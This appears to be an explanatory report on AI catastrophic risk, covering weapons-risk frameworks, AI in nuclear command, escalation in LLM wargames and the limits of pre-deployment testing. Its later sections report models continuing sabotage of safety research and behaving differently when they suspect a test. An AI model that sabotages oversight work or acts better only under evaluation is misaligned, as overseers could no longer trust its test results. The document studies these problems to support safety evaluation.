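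### Did severity or likelihood decide the developers' priorities?

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a single category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept biological and chemical weapons as a "Tracked Category", with thresholds and required safeguards, but moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a "Research Category", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

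Nuclear weapons clearly meet the severity requirement, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's later explanation emphasizes fissile material and classified knowledge, which suggests that it gave nuclear weapons lower priority because the harm was unlikely and hard to measure. OpenAI says it prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because of severity, and it uses the biological tests as indicators for the whole category.

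Amazon's results cast doubt on that shortcut. Experts judged the instruction to be expert-level in 69 percent of the chemical plans but only 19 percent of the biological ones, so a biological test might miss a model that is much better at chemistry. All five automated weapons tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos 5.1 concerned biology, and its evidence on chemistry came from a few experts. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, a 2026 paper, notes that discussion of misuse has mostly overlooked chemistry.

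Anthropic's policy has narrowed too. In 2024 it covered all four types of weapon, according to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary in a database of AI policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, sets weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological ones. Its upper threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Severity can explain why Anthropic dropped radiological weapons, but not why it dropped nuclear weapons and kept chemical ones, since a nuclear explosion in a city would come much closer to that level of harm than any chemical attack. Likelihood or the difficulty of testing probably played a part. Anthropic still manages nuclear risk, because a separate framework that it wrote to comply with the law covers all four types.

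Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, still has one main level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. That level is set at added expected harm on a severe scale, so both likelihood and severity count. The framework also added a lower level for attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm", where many radiological attacks would presumably belong. The Future of Life Institute found in November 2025 that work on weapons risk at Meta and xAI concentrated on chemical and biological threats.

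Radiological weapons fit OpenAI's reasoning worst. They need no fissile material or classified design, so the material-control argument doesn't apply to them, yet OpenAI puts them in the same category as nuclear weapons. The better reason for giving them low priority is that they would probably kill few people. That reason holds under the 2025 framework, where severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. It is weaker under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which counts any incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, because cleaning up a contaminated city centre could cost more than $1 billion even if nobody died. OpenAI still mentions only biological and chemical threats in that document's risk levels, although the one material uplift that Amazon found was radiological.

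## What controls does AI need inside nuclear command and other dangerous systems?

A government that uses AI in nuclear command has to keep it out of the launch decision and control how it shapes the evidence and advice behind that decision. Most public commitments so far concern the decision itself. That leaves a large gap, because a leader with a few minutes to decide can do little more than accept or reject what the system presents.

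The United States still seems to be at an early stage of using AI in nuclear command. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear operations were a lower priority for AI at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Some nuclear work continues, including on cybersecurity.

### Where an AI error could enter

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state manages its nuclear weapons and orders their use. The process starts with satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars pick up the missile some minutes later. AI could help tell a launch from a forest fire or a glint of sunlight, but it could also raise a false alarm or miss a real attack. No country has data from a real nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train and evaluate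 such a system on test launches and simulations.

Officers then assess whether the signal is real, who launched the missile and where it is heading. An AI could combine satellite, radar and intelligence reports into one estimate, which could hide a disagreement between them. If the satellites show five missiles and the radars show none, a combined figure of "70 percent likely" leaves out the most important fact, which is that the sensors disagree.

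The next step is advice, which includes options, predictions of the enemy's response and an estimate of the time left. An AI could exaggerate the danger of delay or omit the option of waiting. At the decision step, an AI with authority to launch would turn any earlier error directly into an attack. The Soviet Union came closest to automating this step with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which it built to allow retaliation after its leaders were dead. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker still had to take the last action.

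Finally, the order has to reach the crews, who check that it is genuine. An AI that guards the network could block a real order because it looks like an intrusion, or let a forged one through. Weapons must fire whenever a proper order arrives and never without one, but a change that helps meet one requirement often makes the other harder to meet.

People at a later step can correct an earlier error, but only if they have some information that the error has not affected.

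### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet command centre near Moscow indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The system gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether it was real. Relations between the two countries were very tense, as a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov reported that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that Soviet early-warning satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

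Petrov doubted the warning for reasons that did not come from the satellite data. He thought a real American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew the system was new, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

A good AI system might have checked the satellite image against the position of the sun and rejected the alarm within seconds. But a system trained without examples of this kind of reflection could have made the same mistake, then sent the general staff a fluent summary that reported five launches with high confidence and listed ways to retaliate. Petrov distrusted his equipment partly because it was unproven, and an officer would have found it harder to doubt a system that had been right for ten years.

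The case doesn't prove that people are reliable. Petrov later admitted that he had been far from sure, and another officer might have passed the alarm on. That would not necessarily have led to war, because his superiors could also have waited for the radars. American officers dealt with similar alarms in 1979, when someone loaded a training exercise into a live warning computer, and in 1980, when a computer chip failed. They too checked sensors that the fault had not affected.

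### Could better data lower the danger?

Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear and AI policy in the US government, argues that AI belongs throughout nuclear command except in the decision to use the weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he calls a complete ban "profoundly wrong" because AI could greatly improve early warning and detection. The history of false alarms supports this, since better analysis could have caught the cloud reflection that caused one of them. Earlier detection would also give leaders more time to decide.

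Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year. About 99 percent of its alarms will then be false, even if it never misses an attack. If AI cuts false alarms to one a century, about 91 percent of its alarms will still be false, so officers will still have to doubt the system.

A warning system that gives fewer false alarms can still increase the danger if officers trust it too much. Suppose the old system gives a false alarm every 10 years on average, and the new one every 100 years. If officers reject 99 percent of the old system's false alarms, they will accept one every 1,000 years on average. If they come to trust the new system and reject only 80 percent, they will accept one every 500 years, which is twice as often. The new system is safer only if they reject more than 90 percent of its false alarms, and they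 may not manage that because they would have very few chances to practise.

### Why a human decision may not be enough

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to travel between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in half that time or less. Officers need some of that time to detect the launch, assess it and reach the president, who could then have less than ten minutes to decide. That is too little time to examine how an AI reached its estimate.

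People also tend to accept a machine's answer when they are busy or under stress, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, warns that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments define which decisions people must make.

Even a leader who resists this habit can choose only among the options on offer. If an AI presents three kinds of retaliation and predicts that the country will lose its own missiles if it hesitates, the leader makes the decision but the AI has largely shaped it. Requiring a person's involvement, usually called keeping a human in the loop, does not prevent this.

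### The Minab strike

The nearest real example comes from conventional war. On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of the causes, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on unnamed officials who took part in an unreleased Pentagon investigation.

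The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed new walls and entrances by 2017, and a painted wall and a football pitch by 2018. One analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database.

The old entry went into Maven, Palantir software that uses AI to combine more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. The site was among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had spent hours on target lists in earlier conflicts, but this time the work took several minutes, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, although the officials could not explain why. The Pentagon had also cut the command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one,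 and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

The officials describe overreliance on the AI as one of several causes. Palantir replies that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, because software can work as designed while its users assume that it does more. An old database entry and a rushed schedule could have killed the same children without any AI, but the software's speed probably made the schedule easier to meet. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

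A policy that only required a person to take part would probably not have stopped the strike. Analysts, lawyers and commanders traditionally take part in targeting, and nobody has suggested that Maven fired the missiles by itself.

### What language models do in simulated crises

Researchers have tried to learn what advice AI might give by having language models play national leaders in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with five models that are now obsolete. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran an invented country for 14 days and chose among 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack.

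All five models escalated at first, even when the simulation began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in 0.1 to 0.2 percent of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training in about 7 percent. Even a small share of actions can mean more than one attack per simulation. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's 0.2 percent came to an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulation. Rivera and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept.

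In a later and much more publicised study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

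News reports often say that the models made nuclear threats or escalated in 95 percent of the games. The paper uses this figure for two results. In 95 percent of games (20 of 21), both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, and at least one side did so in every game. In 95 percent of games, at least one side reached what Payne calls tactical nuclear use, meaning a limited nuclear strike or a higher step.

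The 95 percent figure may overstate how often anyone used a nuclear weapon. It includes two steps above a limited strike that are threats to destroy cities, not attacks. Payne records three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The figure also includes the results of random accidents, in which the game moved a model's nuclear-level choice one to three steps up the ladder.

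Counting by game also makes rare choices look common. An average game had about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 10 percent chance of crossing the line, 96 percent of games would include at least one crossing. King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, gives the 95 percent figure but also calls full nuclear war rare. It happened three times, once by a model's deliberate choice and twice by accident, as the LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* emphasises. The post also objects that accidents could only make a choice more aggressive, never less.

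### Do the games predict a real crisis?

Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that chose the higher level of escalation gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. A threat against cities earned its full value only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the models were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. A player who launched a full nuclear attack could win outright if the opponent did not do the same on that turn, whereas a real leader would expect retaliation.

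In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, used different rules from Payne's and found very different behaviour. Two AI-run countries with nuclear weapons set their own goals and described their moves freely. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received extra tactical weapons. Nuclear attacks began only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they can't tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. They propose running a few hundred games with a single model to find out.

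Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use the weapons. Private doubts seldom appear in the texts models learn from. Panda and Reddie also argue that a game between models is evidence about models, not about how human leaders would behave.

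The way researchers present the question also affects whether models refuse. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in a board game.

So the games are useful as a warning that a model's restraint can depend on the situation, but the 95 percent figure does not predict how often AI advice would lead to nuclear war. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 reached the limited-strike step only 17 percent of the time and lost every game. In games with a deadline, it reached that step every time and won 75 percent of the games. The games with deadlines also used different stories about the crisis, so the deadlines may not fully explain the change. But real nuclear crises have deadlines, and anyone who tested the model only without one would have thought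 it much safer than it was.

The models also never chose any of the eight steps that involved a concession, even when they were losing. An adviser that never suggests conceding would be dangerous even without the authority to launch weapons.

### What have governments promised?

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration made an unusually broad promise to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing", the promise also covers warning and advice. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that Britain and France adopted versions of it later that year.

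On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed something narrower, the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House wording quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Vaddi regards the matching sentences in the two governments' summaries as a success but would not call them an agreement. Under that wording, either country could automate everything up to the decision.

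The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes further by demanding human control and oversight of entire nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems will never start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

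The General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command does not bind governments, and *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. The United States voted no, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. American diplomats had objected to a companion resolution on military AI because they feared it could lead to centralised global control of the technology. The United Nations reported that the companion resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, so resistance was much wider to the one on nuclear command.

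Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That wording would cover conventional war as well as nuclear weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer account from Chinese state media, in which Xi called on the two countries to keep AI under human control.

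VOA found that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have yet to decide what counts as a major military action. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

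Verification would be hard even with a written agreement. An inspector can count missiles, but a country could add AI to its warning software overnight without any visible change. The promises are therefore weak evidence of what either military has built, but they are still worth having because they give officials in each government a reason to refuse proposals to automate.

### How nuclear power regulators approach AI

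Civil nuclear regulators have gone into more detail. In September 2024, the American, British and Canadian regulators jointly published principles for AI in nuclear facilities. The regulators consider how serious a failure of the AI would be and how much the AI can do without a person. A tool that helps staff search technical documents, such as the one at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, ranks low on both. An AI that adjusted a reactor by itself would rank high and would need far stronger evidence of safety.

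The regulators expect established engineering principles, such as defence in depth, to also apply to AI. Because an AI component's failure rate is hard to estimate, the design around it should keep the plant safe when the component fails. A similar rule applies to chemical plants, where a conventional shutdown system can override a bad AI decision.

A reactor suits this approach because it has a fairly safe state to fall back on. Control rods can stop the chain reaction, after which the main task is cooling the fuel. An unnecessary shutdown costs money, so engineers can design protection systems that shut the reactor down when in doubt. Nuclear command has no state that the governments running it would consider equally safe. Doing nothing is right during a false alarm, but a government that fears losing its weapons to a real attack may see delay as the greater danger.

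### Which controls should grow with severity?

The Minab strike and the false alarms suggest that separating the AI from other parts of the system should come first. When the stakes are low, an AI can pass its results straight to the person who needs them. In nuclear warning, officers should also receive the original satellite and radar reports through channels that the AI cannot alter. Otherwise, one fault could produce both the alarm and its apparent confirmation. The AI should also have no connection to the equipment that sends launch orders.

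An AI's authority should depend on the worst mistake it could make, not on its average performance. That authority can also be one-sided, as in the LessWrong post's suggestion that future treaties might use AI systems that could veto an escalation but never start one. The appeal is that a mistaken objection usually causes delay, while a mistaken alarm could contribute to a war. A binding veto would be harder to accept, because an enemy who hacked the system could disarm the country. Letting the AI raise objections that people must answer would keep much of the benefit.

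Reversibility matters because nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, whereas a bomber crew can still turn back. A government can also keep some weapons where a first strike can't destroy them, usually on submarines, so that leaders don't have to decide whether to retaliate before the first warhead lands. ChinaTalk raises the possibility that future AI systems could weaken this control by finding submarines underwater.

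More reviewers help only if they have different information. If five people each have an even chance of spotting a wrong target, and they work independently, only 1 error in 32 gets past them all. But if they all rely on the same outdated entry, they may all miss the error. At Minab, a recent satellite image would probably have helped more than another reviewer's approval.

Applied to four uses of AI, these controls might look like this:

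| Use | What one error could do | What the AI may do | Check before anyone acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching manuals at a nuclear plant | Mislead a repair | Answer questions | The user reads the original page |
| Proposing targets in a conventional war | Kill hundreds of people | Propose targets but never approve them | Someone studies recent images without seeing the AI's ranking |
| Nuclear early warning | Help to start a nuclear war | Flag signals and raise doubts | Officers compare separate satellite and radar reports |
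| Nuclear launch decisions and orders | Start a nuclear war | Nothing | People decide and authenticate the order without AI |

A military could test its human checks by planting errors in exercises and recording how many the staff catch. The result in the earlier example depended on whether officers rejected 80 or 99 percent of false alarms, and exercises could roughly measure that rate. If staff catch fewer errors as the pace rises, commanders should slow the pace or add reviewers before letting the AI produce more.

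The main drawback of these controls is that they slow decisions. Liao notes that China's military wants AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and American commanders at the start of the Iran war wanted speed too. A government may fear that it will lose if it acts more slowly than its rival. That fear is more reasonable for conventional targeting than for nuclear warning, where taking an extra minute to check a second sensor also protects the country doing the checking. A state can therefore adopt the strictest nuclear controls without waiting for a treaty or trusting its rival to do the same.

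## How far can an AI system's behaviour be predicted before it is used?

Anyone who releases an AI model, or connects one to something dangerous, relies on predictions about what the model will be able to do, what it will tend to do, and what people will do with it. A model that can explain a dangerous method may refuse almost every time someone asks. If it explains the method, the harm still depends on whether the person who asked is willing and able to use it.

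A model learns its abilities and habits from its training data, so developers can't predict them from a design the way engineers can predict how a relief valve will behave. They have to train the model and then test it.

### Forecasting abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities of language models. Small models scored no better than chance on certain tasks, such as arithmetic with several digits, and larger ones suddenly did well. Nobody could have predicted the larger models' scores by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. For example, if a ten-digit answer counts only when all ten digits are right, steady improvement on each digit produces a sudden leap in the score.

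This reply is less reassuring for safety than it sounds, because an attacker needs every step to work, as in the ten-step attack plan described earlier. The all-or-nothing score may therefore best reflect the danger. A developer could predict a sudden jump in that score by tracking the smoother measure, but only after working out which measure matters.

Such leaps still happen. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network with strong defences and had models try to break into it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so the result may overstate their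 ability. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told The Irish Times that a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology would typically take slow and expensive laboratory experiments.

Developers have one measure, called loss, that usually changes smoothly. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and loss measures how badly it does so. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

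Forecasting a model's general strength is not enough to predict which abilities it will have. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, lists the abilities that appeared at each level of loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason in steps. At about 0.76, a model began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted that these abilities would appear at these values. More should appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be and warns that "we may not be testing for them today".

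Even pretraining loss, the smooth measure, began to fall much faster this year. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then at a rate of about 0.156 a year after the trend changed in February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken about two years and nine months on the old trend, but takes less than five months at the new rate. A safety team that had used the old trend to schedule its next biology tests for when loss reached 0.70 would have run them more than two years late.

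The size of the break is uncertain, because OpenAI published figures for only 13 models and few of them came after the break. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that a change in how OpenAI's models split text into pieces could also have distorted the figures.

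Loss also doesn't reflect anything developers do after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although they were released nearly three years apart. Over that period, METR's estimate of the length of programming tasks that OpenAI's models could complete, measured by how long they take a person, rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, according to figures in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Most of this 90-fold increase came from training models to reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability and attributed this to reasoning models.

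Inside information does not seem to solve the problem of prediction. METR investigated Anthropic this autumn and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic telling investors that it has in the past failed to identify an acceleration until after it had happened.

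Forecasts can also overestimate progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI's staff use its models. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that the models could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than two influential forecasts had implied. Naam attributes this to tests that favour tidy tasks with a clear right answer, while real work is messy. Both criticisms could be right, since a model's test scores can rise faster than expected while its usefulness lags behind.

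### How well did experts predict AI's effect on biology?

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts to predict both a test score and a laboratory result. In a study published in July 2025, it asked when AI would match a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most experts expected this after 2030. SecureBio's tests showed that OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025.

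The institute's second survey was about the large laboratory trial with 153 beginners. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete the three core tasks. Thirty of the 77 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

| Median forecast | Internet only | AI and internet |
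|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, predicting almost eight times the true figure for the AI group. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it is for beginners. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

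Experts therefore underestimated how quickly models would become able to answer questions and overestimated how quickly beginners would achieve results with them. Because these errors run in opposite directions, a regulator can't apply the same correction to every forecast. It has to know whether a forecast is about what a model can answer or what beginners can achieve with it. A question such as "when will AI help terrorists?" mixes the two.

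Forecasts of what people will do are harder still to check. Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Almost everyone in the survey expected no such outbreak, so if 2028 passes without one, nobody will know who had the better estimate.

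After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. When the institute asked them to imagine a later trial in which AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. They evidently thought skill was just one of several obstacles.

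University of Cambridge research published in July 2026 found that Boko Haram militants had used chatbots from five companies for combat operations and weapons engineering as well as propaganda, according to the Irish Times. A developer could have measured beforehand how well its model answered questions about explosives, but it could not have learned from any test of the model which armed group would adopt the technology, or when.

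### How many clean tests are enough?

A developer that wants to know what a finished model tends to do can run it many times and count the failures. Suppose it runs *n* independent tests and sees none. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still give a clean record 5 percent of the time is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

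This is called the rule of three, and it gives an upper bound on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence. The last column of the table uses $168, the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run in AISI's simulated network, as a rough price for testing an AI agent on a long task.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Cost at $168 a test |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | $50,400 |
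| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $504,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | $504 million |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | $504 billion |

A model that passes all 3,000 tests could still fail 1,000 times a day if a million people a day make the kind of request tested. A single failure in those tests would raise the upper bound on its failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument about flight-control software in 1993. They calculated that even testing many copies side by side would take far too long to confirm aviation's one-in-a-billion target. They also rejected the usual solution, in which several teams write separate versions of the software and the versions vote. The calculation for such a system assumes that the versions fail independently, and showing that to the required standard would also take an impossible amount of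 testing.

AI developers are better placed to run large numbers of tests, because a chatbot answers a short question in seconds and the largest services handle billions of requests a day. Three billion short tests could be possible. It is harder to make the tests independent and similar to real use. If 3,000 tests consist of 100 rewordings of each of 30 questions, and all rewordings of a question pass or fail together, the developer effectively has 30 tests and a bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 10. Someone also has to grade the answers correctly, and the argument that passing the tests shows the system is safe may be wrong.

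A tendency also changes with the situation. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no instances. In a later round with newer models, AISI again found no unprompted sabotage. But when it started each model partway through a job whose earlier steps had already begun to undermine the research, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3 percent of the time, and an early version of Opus 4.7 never did. A bound of 3/*n* from the unprompted tests would have been correct for that situation but badly wrong for jobs where sabotage was already under way.

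AISI's testers also raise the possibility that a sophisticated model would sabotage work only when confident of success. More tests of the same kind would not reveal such a model, because it would pass all of them.

### Predicting rare failures from smaller samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from each test. A model's answers vary, so the same request might produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. A tester who looks at one answer will almost certainly see a refusal and miss the 1 in 1,000 probability of harm. Jones and colleagues measure this probability for every request in a sample, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to those they would expect in a much larger sample.

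The extrapolation relies on how the highest probability of a harmful answer changes with the size of the sample. For each tenfold increase in size, the logarithm of that probability shrinks towards zero by about the same proportion. Suppose the worst request among 100 produces a harmful answer 1 time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst among 1,000 does so 1 time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the worst request among 10,000 will produce one about 1 time in 460, and the worst among 100,000 about 1 time in 60. A developer could therefore predict harmful answers in wider use from a test of 1,000 requests that were all refused.

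Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two now-obsolete Claude models and the base models behind them. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual figure. For forecasts about the single worst request, the share was 72 percent across all the sample sizes they tried. The average error in those forecasts was roughly a factor of 50, because some were very far off. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and the method made them 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole sample.

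Each safety integrity level differs from the next by a factor of ten, so even a good forecast of this kind could put a safeguard in the wrong level. The method also assumes that real requests come from the same source as the test requests and that nobody adapts to the model's refusals, but attackers do adapt. Jones and colleagues report success across up to three orders of magnitude, whereas forecasting from 1,000 test requests to the billions that a popular model receives in a day would span at least six.

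### What weakens the tests themselves?

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, casts doubt on this assumption. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

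Suppose a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test. If it passed all 3,000 tests but suspected 96 percent of them, only the other 120 would be evidence of its ordinary behaviour. The upper bound on its failure rate would then be 1 in 40 instead of 1 in 1,000.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave differently. The evidence collected in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) is mixed. In one experiment, researchers changed how often models took covert actions by inserting or deleting reasoning about being tested. In another, the same kind of edit had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. In a third, the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

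Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the company's automated behaviour audits of the model, up from between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company said almost nothing about how the behaviour changed. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the audits make the model look too safe or too dangerous.

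Models often identify a test without mentioning it. When AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3 percent of interactions, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Washington think tank IAPS. Its predecessor identified fewer tests but mentioned them more often. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for signs of recognition in the internal activity of six models. In all six, the researchers could use this activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones better than chance, but it did not reliably predict whether the model would mention a test.

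Reflection, the company behind the open-weight model Beam, compared how often Beam mentioned being tested during safety tests and during ordinary use. In most of the tests, the rate was about the same as in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* rightly notes that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

Better test design can help. In work listed in METR's *Notes*, researchers used AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests and 36 tests of ability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a planted temptation. Designers can remove such clues one at a time, but models are getting better at detecting them. The situations that matter most here, such as a weapons project or a nuclear alert, are also hard to fake convincingly because there are few real examples to copy.

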